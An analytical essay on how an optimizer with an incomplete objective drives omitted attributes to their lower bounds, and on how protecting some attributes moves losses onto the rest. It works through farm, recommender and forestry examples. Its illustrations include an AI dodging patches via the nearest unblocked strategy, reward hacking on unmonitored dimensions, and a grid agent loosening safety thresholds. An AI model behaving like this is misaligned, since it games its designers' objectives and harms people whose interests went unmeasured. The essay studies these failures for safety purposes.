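# How protecting some attributes concentrates an optimizer's damage on the rest

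## The problem of protecting some attributes and leaving others open

An optimizer searches through possible actions for the ones that score highest on some objective, such as the reward a language model receives in training or the number of minutes people spend on a video site. Whoever writes the objective almost always leaves something out, because they forget it or because nobody knows how to measure it. This does harm because the missing things usually compete with the objective for land, money, time or attention, so the optimizer can score higher by sacrificing them. Designers who notice the damage tend to forbid only the part they have noticed. The effect on everything they leave unprotected is harder to work out than it seems.

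### A farm run for yield

Suppose an automated farm manager decides when to irrigate, how much land to plough and how long the crew works. Its designers have told it to raise yield. They also care about the water in the aquifer under the farm, the condition of the soil, the wildlife along the field edges and the workers' rest, but they left these out of its instructions. Yield and these four things are all *attributes*, measurable features of the world that people value. The four that the designers left out are *omitted attributes*. The instruction to raise yield is a *proxy objective*, an incomplete objective that the designers gave the program in place of everything they care about.

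A *resource budget* limits what the five attributes can receive in total, so more for one means less for another. Time spent working in the field can't be spent resting, and land planted with maize can't also hold a hedge. Real farms have several such limits in different units, but one is enough for the argument, so suppose that hours, water and land all convert into a common unit. Each attribute also has a *lower bound*, the lowest level it can reach. Some lower bounds are physical, since an aquifer can't hold less than no water, and others come from rules, such as a legal limit on shifts. An attribute's *headroom* is the distance from its present level to its lower bound, which is the most it can lose. Much of this framework comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which uses the example of a recommender system whose objective omits community well-being.

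The trade-off between yield and wildlife, at least, is well documented. *Land-use impacts on crop yield*, a 2025 analysis of European farmland, found that more intensive local land use strongly raised yields but reduced both the number and the variety of arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives). It also found that a greater variety of arthropods was associated with better ecosystem services, the benefits that wild species provide to a farm, and that those services were associated with higher yields. A manager that understood this would have a reason to spare some insects even if nobody had mentioned them. The toy farm leaves out this effect by treating its four omitted attributes as useless for yield.

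Programs of this sort exist on a small scale. According to Semafor's *Claude grows tomatoes and crypto pays for it*, a developer in Boise, Idaho, lets Anthropic's Claude decide how much water his tomato plants get. In a more careful trial, a research group at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln entered ChatGPT-4o, by now an old model, in a farm management competition alongside experienced growers. Walters (2026) reports in *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* that the AI-managed plot finished in the top third for yield but had below-average irrigation water-use efficiency. The system also struggled when it lacked inputs such as irrigation costs. A single entry can use a lot of water for many reasons, so this result doesn't demonstrate an optimizer draining an aquifer. It does show how easily the price of an input can be left out of the information a system works with.

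The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when a system optimizes a function of *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He likened this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. The yield-maximizing manager has reason to treat the aquifer this way. As long as it holds water that could go on the maize, a plan that pumps the water scores higher than one that leaves it there, because the objective gives no value to water left in the ground.

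Russell says that an optimizer will often set unmentioned variables to extreme values, but it will leave some alone. The colour of the barn, for example, will stay the same because repainting the barn doesn't grow more maize. An optimizer pushes a variable to an extreme when changing it frees something the objective can use, the optimizer can find that change, and it still has a use for what the change frees.

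Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* quotes Russell's remark and gives the example of a university department that maximizes its publication count. The department does well at first. Then, because time is limited, its members start publishing many variations on the same paper, and research suffers while the count keeps rising. Neth also points out that a proxy can be wrong without leaving anything out. It might include every attribute but weigh them badly, or track something people don't care about because it used to go along with something they do. Those failures differ from the one on the farm, which comes from omission. Designers try to repair omissions one attribute at a time.

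### Blocking one route

If the designers see the aquifer falling and forbid the manager to use the north well, it uses the south well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, described the general pattern in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Some option *X* scores highest, and the designers add a penalty *P* that they believe rules out every version of *X*. The new highest scorer may then be *X′*, the option most similar to *X* that does not trigger *P*.

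His illustration is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. It starts with jokes and helpful errands. As its computing power grows, it finds the option of giving people heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for that. Each such patch works until the AI's range of options widens again. The AI next plans to use cocaine. When the programmers penalize all the known drugs, it researches a drug that isn't on the list. When they penalize all forcible drugging by the AI, it plans to have a separate machine do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use.

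Yudkowsky expects this only under three conditions. The system has to select actions by their consequences, so that the reasons for choosing *X* also favour its neighbours. The domain has to be too rich for anyone to list those neighbours. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, one can forbid the centre square and be sure that no other square does the same job. Finally, the designers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Chess programs don't need to be patched move by move, because the rules define exactly which positions are wins. He adds that people behave this way too. After a law bans a profitable practice, they very often switch to the nearest practice that the wording still allows.

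A commenter on the entry, whom Yudkowsky addresses as Paul, replied that a design of the form "maximize this, except for the following bad solutions" looks so obviously doomed that sensible people will not build it. Yudkowsky answered that the supposedly different designs would probably turn out to maximize something too. People have since relied on patches, contrary to the commenter's prediction. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) describe a field that repeatedly finds models gaming their rewards and patches those rewards, with new gaming tending to appear on dimensions that nobody had monitored. They offer this as an observation and do not measure it.

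The problem of omitted attributes differs from Yudkowsky's story, in which the programmers mostly block *methods* and the same people keep being harmed in much the same way. Forbidding the north well also blocks a method, since the aquifer keeps falling. A rule about the level of the aquifer itself, however the water leaves it, shuts off every well at once. But the manager is still instructed to raise yield, and the best remaining way to do it may be to plough up the field edges or lengthen the shifts, which moves the loss from water to wildlife or to workers' rest. Yudkowsky's argument makes such a shift plausible, but we can't tell from it how large the shift would be.

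### Rules, penalties and rewards

An attribute is *covered* once the designers have dealt with it in any way, and they have three main ways of doing so.

They can forbid the attribute from falling. This raises its lower bound to its present level and leaves it with no headroom, which makes it a *protected attribute*. They can instead set a penalty, which subtracts points from the manager's score for every unit the attribute loses, or a reward, which adds points for every unit it gains.

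Unlike a limit, even a soft one, a penalty sets only how much yield a unit of water must bring in to be worth pumping. Suppose each unit brings in three points' worth of yield. With a penalty of two points a unit, the manager pumps as much as before, and with a penalty of four it stops. If each extra unit helps the crop less than the last, the manager pumps until the next unit would bring in less than the penalty, and the aquifer settles at a level that no one chose. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make this objection in general terms in *Position*, a paper on how engineers train neural networks to meet requirements. A constraint states the level that the system must meet, in units that anyone can check, while a penalty coefficient sets only how much of one goal the system will give up for another. In one of their examples, at least half of a network's parameters had to be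 zero, and it took seven full training runs to find a coefficient that met this requirement without overshooting much. They also worry that people can relax a requirement without anyone noticing, because lowering a coefficient looks like routine tuning. A language model that should never produce an unsafe response may end up producing a few in exchange for a little more helpfulness.

Rules and penalties only stop the manager from taking water. Once the aquifer is holding at its present level, neither gives the manager any reason to put water back. If the designers instead pay for each unit by which the water table rises, the manager will move land, labour and money towards raising it for as long as that pays better than maize. In Wang and Huang's model, an agent divides a fixed stock of effort among many dimensions of quality, and a reward on one dimension increases its weight in that division,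 which draws effort away from the others. So a protected attribute can hurt the others only by redirecting existing demand to them, while a rewarded attribute adds a new demand.

In practice the line is less clean than this. If an attribute would decline when left alone, a rule protecting it has to do more than stop the optimizer from taking from it. In a drought, for example, keeping an aquifer at its present level takes resources. Many of the terms that engineers call penalties are also partly rewards. The kind that Ramirez and colleagues criticize multiplies the whole quantity by a fixed coefficient, so it keeps rewarding improvement after the requirement is met. In their small example, the task is to make cos *x* as low as possible, for *x* between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin *x* under some ceiling between 0 and 1. If the ceiling is replaced with a penalty of *c* times sin *x*, then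 for any *c* below 1 the best choice is *x* = π/2, which ignores the ceiling. For any *c* above 1 it is *x* = 0, which pushes sin *x* much lower than the ceiling required and makes the result on the task worse. No value of *c* makes the best choice one where sin *x* is at the ceiling. A penalty that applies only when an attribute falls below its present level doesn't reward improvement beyond that level, so it makes sense to reserve the word "penalty" for that kind and to count the other as a reward whenever it rewards improvement.

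### What "worse for the rest" can mean

In its simple form, the concentration claim is that when designers protect some of the omitted attributes an optimizer is taking from, the optimizer makes up the shortfall by taking more from those still open. Each open attribute would then lose more than if designers had protected none, and the fewer that remain open, the more each would lose.

This is plausible, but it assumes a lot. The manager must still have a use for what it can no longer get from the aquifer. The soil must have more left to take, and taking it must not have drawbacks large enough to make the manager give up part of the gain. How the losses scale with the number of protected attributes depends on all three conditions.

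The claim also conflates two quantities. *Per-attribute loss* is how far one unprotected attribute falls. *Total harm* is the sum of the harm those losses cause. Attributes differ in *sensitivity*, the amount by which people's utility (their overall well-being) changes for each unit of budget moved into or out of an attribute. Taking a unit from the workers' rest, for example, may hurt people more than taking one from the soil. Harm can also grow faster than loss. Most people can lose an hour's sleep without much trouble, but the fourth lost hour is far worse than the first.

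Protecting one attribute can increase the loss from each of the others without increasing total harm, as an invented example shows. The manager takes three units from each of the four omitted attributes, twelve in all. The designers then protect water. Suppose that taking more from the other attributes gets harder, so the manager replaces only half of the three units it has lost and now takes 3.5 units each from soil, wildlife and rest. The fraction it replaces from the other attributes, here one half, is the *displacement share*. If every unit lost does the same harm, total harm falls from 12 to 10.5, even though each of the three open attributes is worse off. If harm grows with the square of the loss, total harm rises from 36 (four times 9) to 36.75 (three times 12.25), so the rule makes things slightly worse overall. Measuring only the soil would not distinguish these cases, because its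 loss rises from 3 to 3.5 units in both.

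## An optimizer that takes everything it can

In the example with a displacement share of one half, the manager took three units from each attribute and could have taken more. The optimizer in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model continues until its proxy objective can't rise any further, and by then every unprotected omitted attribute has fallen as far as it can. A rule that protects the aquifer therefore can't push the soil any lower, because the soil would reach its lower bound anyway. This helps the designers, but in the same model the loss from a single unprotected attribute can exceed the loss prevented by protecting all the others.

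### The model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a state of the world, *s*, by *L* numbers, one for the level of each attribute that people care about. People's utility, *U*, rises whenever any of these numbers rises. A second function, *C*, represents the resource budget. A state is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, and *C* also rises in every attribute, so more of anything uses up more of the budget. Each attribute *i* has a lower bound *bᵢ*. On the farm, where everything converts into one unit, *C* could be the sum of the five attributes minus the total available.

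The designers choose *J* of the *L* attributes, with *J* smaller than *L*, and write a proxy that increases with each of those *J* and doesn't depend on the rest. The optimizer then moves the world along a continuous path of feasible states. The model requires only that the proxy eventually approach its highest feasible value, or grow without limit if there is no highest value. It doesn't specify how fast the optimizer moves or which attributes it takes from first.

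The results depend heavily on the assumption that *C* rises with every attribute, as a reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, complained. Under this assumption, lowering any attribute frees something the optimizer can use elsewhere. The results therefore apply only to attributes that compete with the objective. They don't cover the colour of the barn, or insects that pollinate the crop, since a manager who wiped them out would lose yield.

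### Every open attribute falls to its bound

According to Theorem 1 of the paper, if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in that state.

Suppose the manager has settled on a state where the water in the aquifer is still above its lower bound. Because *C* rises with water, lowering the water level slightly would free some of the budget, and because *C* is continuous, the freed budget would allow at least a small increase in yield. The proxy includes yield but not water, so the new state would score higher. This contradicts the assumption that the manager settled where the score was highest, so the water must already be at its lower bound. The same reasoning applies to the soil, the wildlife and the workers' rest.

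This argument doesn't depend on what people value. Neth points out that it therefore also applies to a proxy that used to correlate with what they value. If people value *x* but reward *y*, and the two share a budget, the optimizer drives *x* to its lower bound, however closely the two were once correlated.

Protecting attribute *i* raises its lower bound *bᵢ*, and the proof works as before with the new bound. An attribute that the designers leave open still falls to its own lower bound and loses all its headroom, whether they protect none of the others or all of them. The displacement share is therefore zero, and each new rule reduces the total loss by one attribute's headroom. If *m* omitted attributes each have headroom *h* and the designers protect *p* of them, the total loss is (*m* − *p*)*h*. With four omitted attributes and ten units of headroom in each, the manager takes 40 units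 with no rules, 30 with one and 10 with three.

How steeply harm grows with loss also doesn't matter, as long as each loss does its harm separately. When the manager replaced half of what it could no longer take, squaring the losses made a helpful rule harmful. That can't happen here, because no open attribute loses more than it would have without the rule.

The rule also limits how far the optimizer can raise the rewarded attributes. People value yield too, and the manager can no longer use the protected water to grow more maize. Sometimes this loss outweighs the benefit of protection. In an example that Neth gives for another purpose, people value *x* + 2*y*, but the proxy counts only *y*. Neither can go below zero, and the budget requires that 2^(*x*+3) + 2^*y* be at most 20. Suppose the world starts at *x* = 1 and *y* = 2, where utility is 5. The optimizer lowers *x* to zero and raises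 *y* to about 3.6, which raises utility to 7.2. A rule protecting *x* would have kept utility at 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves say that the result of Theorem 1 may not even be suboptimal.

A rule of this kind is also less strict than one of the paper's remedies, which requires the optimizer to hold every omitted attribute exactly constant. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that if the world contained a growing tree whose height the proxy doesn't mention, such an optimizer would have to keep cutting the tree back. A lower bound on the tree's height would stop the optimizer from felling the tree but still let it grow.

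### A recommender with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, a budget that represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Because of the squaring, each extra unit of an attribute uses more of the budget than the last. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers reward the system for revenue and engagement quality. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly.

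The paper gives no lower bounds for this example, so we assume that they are all zero and that the proxy is the unweighted sum of the *J* rewarded attributes. By Theorem 1, the omitted attributes end at zero. The rewarded ones share the whole budget equally, at 10/√*J* each, so final utility is 10√*J*. That is 10 with one rewarded attribute, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four.

Whether that counts as a failure depends on where the system started. If each attribute starts at 4, utility is 16. Rewarding one or two attributes then leaves people worse off, but rewarding three leaves them better off, even though the fourth falls from 4 to 0. This is partly because the starting state uses only 64 of the 100 available units, and the optimizer can use the rest. If each attribute starts at 5, which is the best state the budget allows, every incomplete proxy lowers utility.

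Because of the slack, utility can also rise before it falls. Suppose the designers reward only revenue, and the optimizer uses up the idle budget before it reduces any other attribute. Revenue rises from 4 to 7.2, which brings utility to 19.2. After that, the optimizer can raise revenue only by reducing the other three attributes. By the end, revenue has gained another 2.8 units, the other three have lost 12 in total, and utility has fallen to 10.

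Now let the designers protect some of the three omitted attributes at their starting level of 4, still rewarding only revenue.

| Attributes protected | Final revenue | Loss on each open attribute | Total loss on omitted attributes | Final utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 4 | 12 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 4 | 8 | 13.2 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 4 | 4 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 7.2 | none open | 0 | 19.2 |

Each rule saves four units of something people value and reduces revenue by 0.8 to 1.0 units. Two rules are enough to raise utility slightly above its starting value of 16. With three, the optimizer can use up only the slack.

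### One open attribute is enough

The last open attribute looks harmless in this table because it can lose only four units. Theorem 2 covers the case where an attribute can fall much further.

For a given level of utility *u*, however low, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimization "*u*-costly" if utility is certain to end up at *u* or lower as the proxy approaches its best value. Their theorem rests on the condition that, for every *u*, the set of states that the budget allows and that have utility of at least *u* is *compact*, which here means that the set includes its own edges and doesn't extend forever in any direction. They explain loosely that changing the world too much in any direction gives a result that is either impossible or undesirable. The condition doesn't take the lower bounds into account.

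If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy, any *u* and any omitted attribute *k*, there is a threshold such that optimization is *u*-costly whenever *k*'s lower bound is below it. If the condition fails, an optimizer can maximize some proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

To see why the condition leads to disaster, suppose the lower bounds of every attribute except *k* are fixed. By compactness, one of the feasible states with utility at least *u* has the highest proxy score. Taking a little more from *k* in that state and giving it to a rewarded attribute raises the score, and the new state is feasible if *k*'s lower bound is low enough. The best score over all feasible states is therefore higher than the best score with utility at least *u*, so an optimizer that gets close enough to the best overall score must end in a state with utility below *u*.

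The designers can set the other bounds as high as they like, provided the starting state remains feasible. Even if they protect every omitted attribute but one, the argument still works with the one that remains, so this protection gives no general guarantee.

An invented version of the farm shows how this can happen. Each of the five attributes contributes 1 − *e*^(−*s*) to utility, where *s* is its level on a scale with an arbitrary zero, and the budget limits the sum of the five levels. No attribute can contribute more than 1, so even a huge harvest can't make up for a large loss elsewhere. The designers protect the water, the soil and the wildlife but forget the workers' rest. Yield and the three protected attributes can contribute at most 4 between them. If rest can fall only to 0, it contributes nothing, and the total stays under 4. If it can fall to −3, it contributes about −19, which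 puts the total below −15. With a lower bound of −5, the total is below −143.

The three rules haven't made the workers worse off, since their rest would have fallen to its lower bound without the rules too. But the rules don't limit how much rest the workers lose. Designers who can't protect every attribute therefore need to know how far the unprotected ones can fall, which they can't work out from how many they have protected.

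The theorem does not apply in some worlds because the trade never becomes harmful. Neth gives an example with two attributes whose sum can be at most 5. People value *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y*. For each unit the optimizer moves from *x* to *y*, people lose one unit of utility and gain two. If *x* can fall to −10, utility ends at 20, and if it can fall to −100, utility ends at 110. The optimizer still drives *x* to its lower bound, as Theorem 1 implies, but people are better off when that bound is lower.

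Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 1 gives conditions that are enough to rule out such cases. Each attribute's sensitivity, the slope of *U* divided by the slope of *C*, must never increase as the attribute grows, and it must approach zero. Utility and *C* must each be a sum of one term per attribute, so that the utility more rest adds and the budget it uses don't depend on how much water there is. A unit of any attribute must always use at least some fixed amount of the budget. A summary in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, describes these conditions in terms of money: returns on spending diminish towards nothing, the price of one attribute doesn't depend on the level of another, and nothing ever becomes almost free.

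Together, the conditions mean that as the optimizer moves more budget from rest to yield, each unit does less good through yield than the one before and at least as much harm through lost rest. Beyond some point, every further transfer is a net loss. The minimum price ensures that moving further always means transferring more budget, so these losses add up without limit. The invented farm meets all the conditions, but Neth's example with the sum of 5 doesn't, because its sensitivities stay at 1 and 2.

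The recommender is a poor illustration of Theorem 2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that utility ends below its starting level for every pair of rewarded attributes because the example meets the theorem's conditions. But a sum of squares rises with an attribute only while the attribute is above zero. Pushing diversity from 0 to −1 would use up a unit of the budget instead of freeing one, so the optimizer gains nothing by going below zero, even if negative values are allowed. No incomplete proxy can bring this system's utility below 10, and rewarding a pair lowers utility only if it starts above 14.1. If each attribute started at 3, for a utility of 12, rewarding a pair would leave people better off.

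### Does optimization end below where it started?

In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) traces the problem to incomplete objectives and shared resources. He says compactness ensures that optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually leaves people worse off than at the start. Neth objects that the theorem shows only that people would end up worse off if some lower bound were low enough, and that actual lower bounds may not be.

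Neth's main example again has two attributes, say happiness and beauty. People value their sum, neither can go below zero, and the budget requires that 2^*x* + 2^*y* be at most 20. The best state has both at about 3.32, for a utility of 6.64. An optimizer rewarded only for happiness ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero. If the world started with both at 3, utility has fallen from 6 to 4.25. If it started with both at 2, utility has risen from 4 to 4.25. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. In the second case, beauty reaches zero before its loss cancels the gain in happiness.

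In this example, a slightly lower bound on beauty would reverse the result. If beauty could fall to about −0.26, the optimizer would return people to their starting utility of 4, and if beauty could fall further, they would end up worse off than before. In general, the bound that the theorem requires may be slightly lower than the actual one or far lower. Designers can't tell which from the theorem alone, because the answer depends on the utility function and the budget.

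Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a lower limit. If utility can never fall below zero, the set that is supposed to be compact includes every state that the budget allows. That set is unbounded, because lowering an attribute never breaks the budget. Yet limiting how bad things can get doesn't make the proxy any safer. Neth takes the happiness and beauty example and passes the sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes every number into the range between 0 and 1 without changing their order. The best state and the state that the optimizer reaches both stay the same. From a start with both attributes at 3, utility falls only from 0.998 to 0.986, but people still prefer the start to the end.

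Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that catastrophe doesn't require unlimited utility either. They use a different model, in which rewards always lie between −1 and 1. An outcome is catastrophic if it is clearly worse than what an agent would achieve by acting with no knowledge of the world or of the designers' wishes. To avoid such outcomes, a very capable agent needs an objective that contains a certain amount of information about what the designers want. That amount grows as safe outcomes become rarer and as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about. The basic result relies on the strong assumption that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about the others, though they extend the result to groups of similar outcomes.

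Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. They accept that designers can usually patch any failure of this kind once they know about it, but there are too many to list beforehand. They also write that it remains unclear whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid.

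In place of compactness, Neth proposes two conditions that take the lower bounds as given. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state where utility is highest, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound. The optimizer drives all the omitted attributes to their lower bounds, so it then can't end in a state where utility is highest. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its lower bound now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the present one. The optimizer must then end in a worse state than the one it started in.

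The happiness and beauty example satisfies Minimal Balance from either start, because the best state contains plenty of beauty. It satisfies Actual Balance only from the start with both attributes at 3. Every state without beauty has a utility of 4.25 or less, which is worse than that start's 6 but can be better than the other start's 4. Neth's conditions therefore distinguish the two cases, which compactness couldn't. Applying the sigmoid doesn't change whether the conditions hold, since Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank.

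A protected attribute can't make Actual Balance true, because it is already at its lower bound. Each new rule therefore leaves fewer attributes that could satisfy the condition, and once the designers have protected every omitted attribute, the condition fails. But an optimizer can still do harm when the condition fails. In the recommender with every attribute at 4, a state with no community well-being can have a utility of 17.3, which is better than the starting 16. The same is true of diversity and of engagement quality, so no single omitted attribute satisfies Actual Balance. Yet an optimizer rewarded only for revenue ends at a utility of 10, because it removes all three at once, and Actual Balance only covers the loss of one at a time. A weaker condition is enough for Neth's argument, that every feasible state with *all* the omitted attributes at their lower bounds is worse than the start.

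A proxy that includes every attribute people value can still lead an optimizer to sacrifice some of them if it trades them off at the wrong rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies such proxies, which rise with every valued attribute. When the attributes can vary only within a limited range, some proxy of this kind will push utility down to a given level or lower exactly when utility is that low somewhere on the frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent is trained to care about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxy that rises with both leads it to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely.

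For the recommender, the state with revenue at 10 and everything else at zero is on the frontier, so some proxy that counts all four attributes ends in the same state as rewarding revenue alone. A milder mistake does less damage. If the proxy is a weighted sum that gives revenue ten times the weight of each other attribute, utility ends at 12.8. Cross and colleagues prove that very bad proxies exist but don't estimate how likely training is to produce one. Lower bounds limit the damage from bad weights as well as from omissions. If the designers require all four attributes, including revenue, to stay at 4 or above, the worst state left on the frontier has a utility of 19.2, and any proxy that increases with all four leads to at least that much utility.

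### Before the optimizer gets there

Theorems 1 and 2 describe where the optimizer ends up but put no limit on how long it takes to get there. Neth stresses that any conclusion about speed requires further assumptions about the optimizer's path. He adds that it would be foolish to rely on the proxy failing only after we are dead.

Protecting some attributes can make the others fall faster, even if they end up at the same level either way. Suppose the farm manager can move only four units a week into yield, and takes them evenly from the omitted attributes that are unprotected and still above their lower bounds. There are four omitted attributes, and each starts ten units above its bound. With no protection, each loses one unit a week and reaches its bound after ten weeks. If the designers protect two of them, the other two each lose two units a week and reach their bounds after five.

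At the end of week five, each open attribute has lost ten units instead of the five it would have lost without the rules. The total loss is 20 units either way, but if harm grows with the square of the loss, the rules have doubled the harm from 100 to 200. By week ten, however, the rules have halved the harm. It is still 200 because the two open attributes had nothing more to lose after week five, whereas without the rules it would have reached 400.

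The weekly limit is an extra assumption, and an optimizer that emptied one attribute before starting on the next would reach the same end by a different path. But people may well stop an optimizer before it finishes. Neth suggests stopping it as soon as utility starts to fall, but warns that the drop can be hard to notice when some of what matters is hard to measure. If the designers dismiss the manager after five weeks, the concentration claim is true, even though, by Theorem 1, it would have been false in the long run.

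## How losses change as more attributes are protected

The optimizer in Theorem 1 has unlimited demand, so it was already taking all it could from the soil before anyone protected the water. Many demands are limited. A farm with a contract for a set tonnage of maize needs only a certain amount of water, land and labour, and a manager that can't get enough from the aquifer has a reason to make up the shortfall elsewhere.

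Suppose there are *n* omitted attributes, all with the same headroom and equally hard for the optimizer to take from, and losing a unit of any of them does the same harm. The designers protect some of them and leave *k* open. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration, but ecologists and economists have published models with the same structure for nature reserves, fisheries and forests.

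### A fixed requirement

Suppose the optimizer must take exactly *R* units in total from the omitted attributes, however hard they are to obtain, and takes the same amount from each open one. Each of the *k* open attributes then loses *R*/*k*. With ten attributes and *R* = 10, the losses are as follows:

| Open attributes (*k*) | Loss on each | Total loss | Total squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
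| 5 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

The first nine rules leave total loss at *R*, so if harm is proportional to loss, they redistribute the harm without reducing it. If harm grows with the square of each attribute's loss, total harm is *R*²/*k*, and the nine rules multiply it by ten. Only the tenth rule brings the harm to zero, because it protects the last attribute.

When *k* attributes are unprotected, protecting one of them raises the loss on each of the others by *R*/(*k*(*k* − 1)). The first rule adds 0.11 units to each of nine attributes, while the ninth adds 5 units to the only one left. Designers who checked the unprotected attributes after two or three rules would therefore find very little wrong.

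Renwick, Bode and Venter (2015), in *Reserves in Context*, use this structure to study what happens around nature reserves. They divide a landscape into parcels, each with the same chance of losing its habitat over some period. Protecting a parcel displaces a fraction of its expected loss onto the unprotected parcels, which share it equally. When the fraction is 1, this is the fixed requirement. One of their landscapes has 225 parcels and a 20 percent risk, so on average 45 parcels lose their habitat. Suppose a conservation group protects 75 parcels. With full displacement, the risk to each of the other 150 rises to 30 percent, and the expected loss is still 45 parcels. With half displaced, the risk is 25 percent and the expected loss is 37.5. Renwick and colleagues point out that if every parcel is equally rich in species, reserves under full displacement don't change the number of species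 that survive.

So far the open attributes have had unlimited headroom. If each instead has a headroom of 4, it loses *R*/*k* or 4, whichever is smaller. Three open attributes can still supply the 10 units by losing 3.33 each. Two lose 4 each and supply only 8, and one supplies only 4. The optimizer can't meet the requirement once *k* falls below *R* divided by the headroom, here 2.5, and from then on each new rule reduces the total loss. Total squared loss rises to 33.3 with three attributes open, then falls to 32 with two and 16 with one.

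An optimizer couldn't meet a large enough requirement even with no attributes protected. If it needed 40 units or more, all ten attributes would already be at their lower bounds, so protecting some of them wouldn't lower the rest any further, as in Theorem 1. The model doesn't cover what an optimizer does when it falls short. It might settle for less or find an eleventh attribute that nobody had listed.

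### When taking more gets harder

A fixed requirement is a strong assumption even for fishing fleets, where it is often made. Buxton, Hartmann and colleagues (2014), in *When Is Spillover from Marine Reserves Likely to Benefit Fisheries?*, give the example of a subsistence fishery that must land a certain catch each year to feed its population. In their main analysis, they instead hold fishing effort constant and move all of it from the reserve to the waters still open to fishing. They acknowledge that a closure could reduce effort by making fishing less accessible or more expensive. *Accounting for tourism benefits in marine reserve design* also keeps total effort constant, and describes this as realistic in many places where management outside the reserve is weak. It predicts that effort will adjust in a well-managed fishery.

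In a more general model, the optimizer chooses how much to take. Suppose *R* units in total are worth *vR* − (*β*/2)*R*² to it. The first unit is worth *v*, and *β* sets how quickly the value of each further unit falls, as when each extra litre of water helps the maize a little less. Taking *x* units from one attribute reduces the optimizer's payoff by (*γ*/2)*x*², so *γ* sets how quickly an attribute becomes harder to take from, as when pumps have to draw from deeper underground.

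The optimizer takes from an attribute until the next unit is worth only what it costs, which happens when *v* − *βR* = *γx*. The left side is the same for every open attribute, so it takes the same amount from each, and *R* = *kx*. Solving for *x* gives the loss on each open attribute:

*x* = *v*/(*γ* + *βk*)

If *β* is zero, each unit is worth as much to the optimizer as the last. The loss in each open attribute is then *v*/*γ* however many are open, so protection displaces nothing. The optimizer was already taking from each attribute until another unit wasn't worth taking, and losing access to the aquifer doesn't make soil any more valuable to it. If *γ* is zero, taking is free, and the optimizer stops at a total of *v*/*β*, when another unit would be worth nothing. This total is again a fixed requirement, so the optimizer takes from the open attributes everything it can no longer take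 from the protected ones.

Between these extremes, the displacement share follows from the formula for *x*. Protecting one of *k* open attributes costs the optimizer *v*/(*γ* + *βk*) units. The loss on each of the other *k* − 1 attributes then rises from *v*/(*γ* + *βk*) to *v*/(*γ* + *β*(*k* − 1)). Adding up those increases and dividing by what the optimizer lost gives

displacement share = *β*(*k* − 1)/(*γ* + *β*(*k* − 1))

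If the designers protect several attributes, the same formula holds with *k* − 1 replaced by the number of unprotected attributes. With *v* = 10, *β* = 1 and *γ* = 2, it gives these results.

| Open attributes (*k*) | Loss on each | Total loss | Displacement share of the next rule | Total squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 8.3 | 82% | 6.9 |
| 5 | 1.43 | 7.1 | 67% | 10.2 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 5.0 | 33% | 12.5 |
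| 1 | 3.33 | 3.3 | 0% | 11.1 |
| 0 | none open | 0 | none open | 0 |

When only one attribute is left open, its loss is four times what it was with ten open, compared with ten times under the fixed requirement. Every rule reduces the total loss. The first rule reduces it least, because the nine attributes still open can each supply a little more with almost no added difficulty, whereas it soon becomes hard to get more from a single one.

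### The same formula in forestry

Murray, McCarl and Lee (2004), in *Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs*, reached an equivalent formula from the economics of timber. When a government sets a forest aside, less timber reaches the market, the price rises and owners elsewhere cut more trees. If all the forests store the same carbon per unit of timber, the share of the saving that leaks away is

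*e*/(*e* − *E*(1 + *Φ*))

Here *e* is the percentage by which owners increase their harvest when the price rises by one percent, and *E*, a negative number, is the percentage change in the amount buyers want after the same price rise. *Φ* is the amount of timber the reserve used to supply divided by the amount from everywhere else.

In the attribute model, the value of one more unit to the optimizer corresponds to the price. The optimizer takes an amount from each open attribute proportional to that value, so *e* is 1. Its demand has elasticity *E* = −*γ*/(*βk*), and protecting one of *k* attributes makes *Φ* equal to 1/(*k* − 1). Substituting these into the timber formula gives exactly the displacement share above.

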